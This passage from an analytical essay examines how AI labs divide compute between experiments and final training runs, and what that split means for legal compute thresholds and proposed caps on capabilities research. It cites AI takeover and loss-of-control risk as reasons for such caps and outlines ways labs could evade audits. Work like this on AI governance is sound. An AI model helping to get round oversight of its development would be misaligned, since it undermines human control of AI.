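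A stall in the gains from larger training runs might well raise the share of experiment compute that goes to unfamiliar methods. As long as larger runs reliably produce better models, a research manager who backs an unfamiliar method gives up an almost certain gain for a small chance of a big one. A stall would remove that almost certain gain. It would also give new methods more time to catch up, because the established method would improve only through efficiency gains.

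Still, a lab would probably first try options closer to its current methods, as OpenAI did after GPT-4.5. A completely different method would become its most promising option only after it had exhausted reinforcement learning, synthetic data and modified transformers. That could take years, during which the lab would spend most of the freed compute improving existing methods.

Sutskever's comparison of SSI with the large labs also depends on how much of their experiment spending goes to alternatives to current methods. Patel noted that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI's total funding. Sutskever answered that the large labs divide their research among many products and kinds of data, while SSI can concentrate. SSI could match OpenAI's spending on alternatives if it were 5% of $6 billion, or $300 million a year, but not if it were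 30%, or $1.8 billion.

### What the research startups have shown

Investors have funded a broad search for new methods outside the large labs. Radical Ventures, which invests in such companies, counts more than 40 "neolabs", startups that researchers founded to pursue long-term technical breakthroughs. They raised $40 billion in three years. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in January 2026 at a $1.5 billion valuation (Low, 2026). Low also reports that many top researchers think models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end, though the companies that make them disagree.

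The final runs that Epoch AI matched to OpenAI's 2024 spending cost about $480 million, less than half of the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence, a British neolab, raised in its first round. Startups like this spend some of their money on staff, and many aren't looking for a successor to current methods. But they have still had much more money for experiments than one lab could free by cancelling its final runs, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle.

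So far they haven't produced a successor. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* follows six of the best-funded companies:

| Company | Approach | Released by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | No notable model |
| Thinking Machines | Models and tools for businesses | Inkling, 13th of about 100 models on an independent index at its debut |
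| Reflection AI | Open models | Beam 1.0, which scored 30 when fifth place was 54 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience instead of human data | No general model |
| AMI Labs | World models | No frontier model |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research | No frontier model |

Ineffable and AMI Labs are trying harder to replace current methods than the companies that have released large models. Ineffable's founder, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wants systems to learn from their own experience. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, wants AI agents to be able to predict the consequences of their own actions, which is what he means by a world model. By contrast, Inkling, one of the released models, is a 975-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and Reflection differs from its rivals mainly by publishing its models.

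SSI has been the most secretive. It had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever has said only that its research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", as The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close, but none seems to have followed. Nvidia invested after seeing some of the research, which is mildly encouraging, though it also had other reasons to invest because it sells SSI the chips.

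Smaller companies have shown more, mostly on narrower problems. In August 2026, Accelerated Understanding launched a system that predicts how physical processes develop in space and time. Instead of a transformer, it uses neural operators, which learn to map one physical field, such as a temperature pattern, to another. According to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), the company told Reuters that the system can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as leading language models usually handle. That could be very useful for designing chips or forecasting extreme weather, but the system isn't meant to replace language models.

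Others are competing with current language models directly. Pathway is working on models that reason without writing out their steps and learn from experience, its chief executive told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?*. One startup has already beaten top language models at complex puzzles, but transformers still run every major language model on the market, according to MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs*. Many of the alternatives aim to process long texts with less compute. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, lists hybrids that use linear attention and models that generate text by diffusion, refining a whole passage over several steps. If they succeeded, most of these would count as better recipes, since they would still need large-scale pretraining.

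The lack of a successor is only weak evidence that the search is failing, because the labs looking for one are new. SSI was founded in June 2024, and Ineffable and AMI Labs in late 2025. By comparison, GPT-3 came three years after the transformer. FutureSearch's median forecasts for a frontier model are April 2031 for SSI, October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI Labs, with ranges of more than a decade. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence first. The forecasts for Ineffable and AMI Labs partly reflect how hard it would be to measure their work on existing leaderboards, so they are a poor guide to when either lab might prove its idea.

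### From idea to proof to scale

Someone has to think of a new method, find out that it works, and then scale it up. These steps overlap, and the dates of past breakthroughs are approximate.

| | Idea | Convincing evidence | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2010 or 2011 | 2012 | Over the following years |
| Transformer | By 2017 | 2017, for translation | 2020, with GPT-3 |
| o1 | Research under way by May 2024 | By September 2024 | 2025, with GPT-5 |

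The first date for AlexNet is when Sutskever realized what training very large networks might make possible, by his account in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*. The basic design, the convolutional network, was already more than twenty years old, so one could also say the idea waited decades for faster chips and more data. The date for o1 is inferred from Nvidia's statement that Sutskever led the research behind it and from his departure from OpenAI in May 2024.

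Extra experiment compute would most clearly help a lab recognize sooner that an idea works. The lab could test more ideas at the larger scales where a method like the image transformer starts to outperform alternatives, and it could repeat tests that gave ambiguous results. There is good evidence that the scale of a test affects its result, but it is much less clear how many promising ideas have yet to be tested at larger scales, because researchers rarely publish the ideas they abandon.

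Scaling up a new method depends more on having a large block of chips than on the budget for experiments. GPT-3 used nearly 14,000 times as much compute as the big version of the original transformer, and no lab had chips set aside for that in 2017. OpenAI already had large clusters when it released o1-preview, and it released GPT-5 eleven months later. If progress with current methods stalled, a successor could use the chips that labs had bought for larger pretraining runs, so scaling it up would probably be fast. It would take longer if the new method needed something chips can't supply, such as data from robots.

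The effect on the first step is the most uncertain, and it matters the most if ideas are as scarce as Sutskever believes. His own account of the age of research suggests that experiments do help: people tried one thing after another until something interesting happened. Suppose that a successor would take five years to conceive, two to prove and one and a half to scale up. In the Cobb-Douglas model, 11% more experiment compute speeds up research by about 5%, and twice as much speeds it up by 37%. The time saved would be:

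| Experiment compute | If it speeds up only the proof | If it speeds up the idea as well |
|---|---|---|
| 11% more | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| Doubled | 6 months | 23 months |

These figures assume that the search for alternatives gets its full share of the extra compute. Even if it does, the right-hand column is probably too generous, because the experiments that give people new ideas are often small, and small experiments already use a negligible part of a lab's compute.

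## What the split means for limits on training compute

Laws that single out the most powerful AI models mostly identify them by the size of the training run. If final runs take about a tenth of a lab's development compute, a limit on their size leaves most of the other nine-tenths unrestricted.

### What the legal thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. None of the three laws forbids large runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one.

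The EU has the most detailed counting rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, except compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed attempts to generate synthetic data. Developers must estimate this total before the large pretraining run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect it to exceed the threshold.

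The guidelines don't explicitly mention failed training runs. By the same logic, the compute used in a failed run is exempt if the developer discards the network and keeps only the lessons, but it counts if the developer starts the next model from the failed network's parameters.

California counts the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications toward its threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The rule doesn't mention experiments or synthetic data. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, even if the run fails.

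New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Its original version covered a model only if the compute to train it also cost more than $100 million, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers also dropped a test of whether a developer had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in aggregate. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law now defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

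| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| A failed run | Counts if the new model reuses its parameters | Not mentioned |
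| Training a teacher model for distillation | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training the models that grade attempts in reinforcement learning | Exempt | Not mentioned |

The EU's exemption for lessons learned by humans may become outdated. It is unclear whether it would still apply if AI agents designed the experiments, read the results and wrote the next training recipe. The Commission says its list may change as the technology does.

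The EU also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### A lab that may not exceed the threshold

Suppose a government turned the American threshold into a ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that a lab with $10 billion a year for development compute had planned a final run the size of Grok 4. At 30% utilization and $2.12 per H100-hour, that run would cost about $1 billion, while a run at the cap would cost about $200 million.

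| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion | 10²⁶ FLOP, $200 million |
| Experiments | $9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The lab can spend the extra $800 million on four more runs at the cap, 40 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4,000 runs of 10²³ FLOP. Its total compute stays the same, and its experiment budget rises by 9%.

The rule does stop the large model. If training efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate Barnett cites, the lab needs about 18 months before a run at the cap can match the one it cancelled. The wait would probably be longer, because scale-dependent innovations would help less once runs stopped growing.

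The cap makes research easier in one way, because the lab can now run tests as large as its final run. Without the cap, a test of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been a fifth of the size of the planned final run, and the lab would have had to extrapolate from it. If the lab used its whole experiment budget on tests of this size, it could run 49 and pick the best. Small experiments continue as before, and Barnett's simulation suggests that many would still be allowed under a much lower cap.

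The counting rules would also matter much more under a ban than they do now. Under the EU's rules, the lab could train four specialist models just under the cap and use their outputs to train a fifth, for about the same $1 billion as the forbidden run. The fifth model's compute total would include generating private training text but not training the specialists. Merging the four networks' parameters into one model would exceed the cap, because the EU counts the compute used for all of them. It's hard to say how close the fifth model would come to the forbidden one, but a ban would give labs a strong reason to try this method.

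### The overhang argument

Some people worry that holding back large training runs would only store up progress for later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training compute. The version of this worry that depends on experiments has five premises, each open to objection.

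1. Large runs stop. A cap stops only the runs above it, and labs would keep training models at the cap. In a stall without a cap, large reinforcement-learning runs might simply take their place.
2. Chips keep accumulating. Deliveries already under contract would keep this true for a year or two. After that, a ban on larger models would remove one of the main reasons to buy more chips.
3. Experiments continue. This premise has the best support, because a cap on run size barely touches experiments. Falling budgets or a safety freeze like OpenAI's could still shrink them.
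4. The experiments produce a better method. Nobody has found a successor yet, and a method that needs scale would look weak in the runs a cap allows. The argument doesn't strictly need a successor, though. Several years of ordinary efficiency gains would do.
5. The installed chips scale the method up quickly. Those chips wouldn't be sitting idle. Customers and researchers would be using them, and the new method might need data or software that doesn't exist yet. If a cap is still in force, it also applies to the new method.

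AI Impacts adds that rapid progress would follow a legal cap only if the cap were suddenly reversed or evaded and labs could then largely catch up to where they would have been without it.

The objection that these chips are busy is weaker than it looks, because a lab can stop experiments far more easily than it can build a data center. The hypothetical lab could put three months of its development compute, worth $2.5 billion, into a single run about 12 times the size of the cap. It would lose three months of research, but it might gladly accept that to scale up a method it already knew worked. Experiment compute is in this sense a reserve for scaling up, and a lab with a lower final-run share has a larger reserve.

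A better objection is that continued research makes progress smoother. Each improvement goes into the next model under the cap, so capabilities keep rising and people have time to notice. Lifland (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. If a rule delays training runs while research continues, unused improvements build up into a "software overhang". Progress could then come in sudden bursts once regulators approve the runs, and in the meantime other countries or companies could steal or copy the improvements.

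Which of these happens depends on whether labs can still train new models while the rule is in force. Suppose the rule lasts two years, and without it the size of final runs and the efficiency of training would each triple every year. Multiplying size by efficiency gives effective training compute, a rough measure of how capable the best model can be. The table assumes chips keep arriving in every case.

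| Rule for two years | Growth in effective training compute during the rule | Further growth available when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 81-fold | None |
| Runs capped at today's size, research continues | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| No new models, research continues | None | 81-fold |
| No new models, no research | None | 9-fold |

Under a cap on run size, research keeps improving the models while the rule is in force, so half the growth (on a logarithmic scale) has come gradually by the time it ends. Only the unused chips remain as an overhang. Lifland's worry fits the third case, in which labs keep learning but can't use what they learn to train models. In practice, a cap would fall somewhere between these two cases, because labs couldn't get the full benefit of scale-dependent innovations until it ended.

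Even an 81-fold jump would only return the lab to where it would have been with no rule, and it would take months, as large runs do. But people who worry about overhangs mostly worry about speed, because a society has less time to react if two years of progress arrive in one. That is one reason to loosen a limit slowly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate rather than an absolute pause. It proposes a hard cap on a lab's total research and development compute, a progressive tax on amounts below the cap, and limits on single runs only as a backstop against evasion.

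### Limiting all of capabilities research

Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, have worked out a limit of this kind in more detail. They want companies to disclose how they use their compute, have auditors check the disclosures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. That category includes experiments, data generation and the training of more capable models, along with any safety work that also makes models more capable. Compute used to train a scrapped flagship or a teacher model, or to generate synthetic text, counts toward the same total, so nobody has to decide where the final run begins.

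The accounting Dean and Larsen describe starts with a log of every job on the company's chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, who ran the job and, depending on the kind of work, the model and data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent. The company then converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much compute sat idle, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

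The company would publish the result perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of around 30 projects it had classified as something other than capabilities work. It would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Anthropic's one-week snapshot from July shows that a lab can already produce figures of this general kind, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify them.

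Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift with invented shares:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Models that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20% of the company's compute, a cut of 46 percentage points. If a tenth of the original 66% went to final runs, banning every final run would affect less than 7% of the company's compute, and the company could move all of that to experiments.

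An earlier proposal from the same group was stricter. It suggested minimum shares of, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities (AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*).

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

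Other estimates also suggest that cutting total compute would slow progress a lot. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in research and development compute would slow progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the slowdown follows a power law, a cut from 66% to 20% would make progress about 2.5 times slower, and a cut to 15% about 3.2 times slower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

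These estimates all depend on how much research needs compute. The time-horizon model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Tadepalli's case for restricting research compute rests on an inference about how much Anthropic added. If AI researchers can substitute for experiments as easily as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate implies, a cap on compute would slow progress less. An argument for a cap even in that case is that it would also limit the compute for running the AI researchers.

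### How a lab could get around it

Dean and Larsen say their basic accounting method isn't robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their main worries include companies doing capabilities research on compute outside the audited pool or labeling capabilities work as something else. Executives could lie, and employees could hide work from executives. They think additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reports.

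When compute moves to customers, a lab could also get around a limit by passing research to an outside firm that rents its models, or by using a rival's models for its own research. Lifland lists both as things auditors would have to rule out. With 51% of compute going to customers, even a small share of it used for disguised research would be large compared with a 20% cap.

Classifying activities is difficult even for an honest company. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that calling all of a company's work capabilities research would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety and gives outsiders access to models, but they would still count an activity as capabilities work when in doubt. They treat activities that need little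 compute as negligible. This makes auditing easier but may let some valuable research through, since researchers have introduced many good ideas with little compute.

An alternative is a deployment lag, which requires a lab to use models that are several months old for its AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equally good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag does more over the long term, and they would combine the two if politics allowed.

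### Where compute for safety should come from

In Dean and Larsen's example, most of the compute that capabilities research loses goes to customers. Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* whether extra compute for safety should come from capabilities research or from customers, and gets a different answer in the baseline case.

Gan's hypothetical lab doubles its compute every six months and gives 50% of it to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way. Gan takes both figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and doesn't present them as estimates.

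Research speed in the model grows with the square root of research compute. Halving research's share therefore slows research to 71% of its previous pace, but the lab finishes only 4.1 months late because its compute keeps growing. Under the same formula, a cut as deep as Dean and Larsen's, from 66% to 15%, would cause a delay of about nine months. This is close to their one-year estimate, but the agreement is weak support because Gan's scenario comes from Dean and Larsen's group.

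A regulator then tries to minimize the risk under two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up in about a year. (If followers really can skip many of a leader's experiments, a rival might need less time.)

Taking compute from capabilities research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. In Gan's main comparison, a unit of safety compute reduces the hazard by 25% more if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers. But slower research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up once the lab reaches the final level of capability.

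Which source is cheaper therefore depends on what share of those chips customers could use after the lab finishes. The two sources cost the same when that share is 63.5%.

| After the lab finishes | Customers' share of compute | Hazard reduction per unit of lost services, if customers pay | If capabilities research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
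| Customers can use none of them | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Gan's main case assumes that customers can use all the freed chips, so the chips should bring in revenue. The best plan of this kind does more of the safety research early and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also allowing cuts to capabilities research lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

The answer reverses if capabilities research starts with more than about 64% of the compute. Each cut to research then causes less delay, and research becomes the better place to take compute from, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that a lab like that should take the compute from research.

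That 73% includes safety work, free users and idle chips as well as capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, idle chips, misuse screening and other research take 15% of compute. Subtracting that leaves 58%, which is below the threshold where the answer changes, even before subtracting free users. Since 73% is a minimum, the true share for capabilities research could be on either side of that threshold.

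Gan's result also depends on safety research being fairly productive. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as the model assumes, taking compute from capabilities research would reduce the hazard less than taking it from customers, because the lab would spend longer at each dangerous level without learning much. The model also assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce the allocation, which Dean and Larsen's auditing is meant to make possible.

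Gan disagrees with Dean and Larsen most about the value of a delay. In Gan's model, a delay deprives customers of services, and its only benefit is more time for safety research. Dean and Larsen want the extra year mainly so that governments can prepare, a benefit that is not counted in Gan's model.
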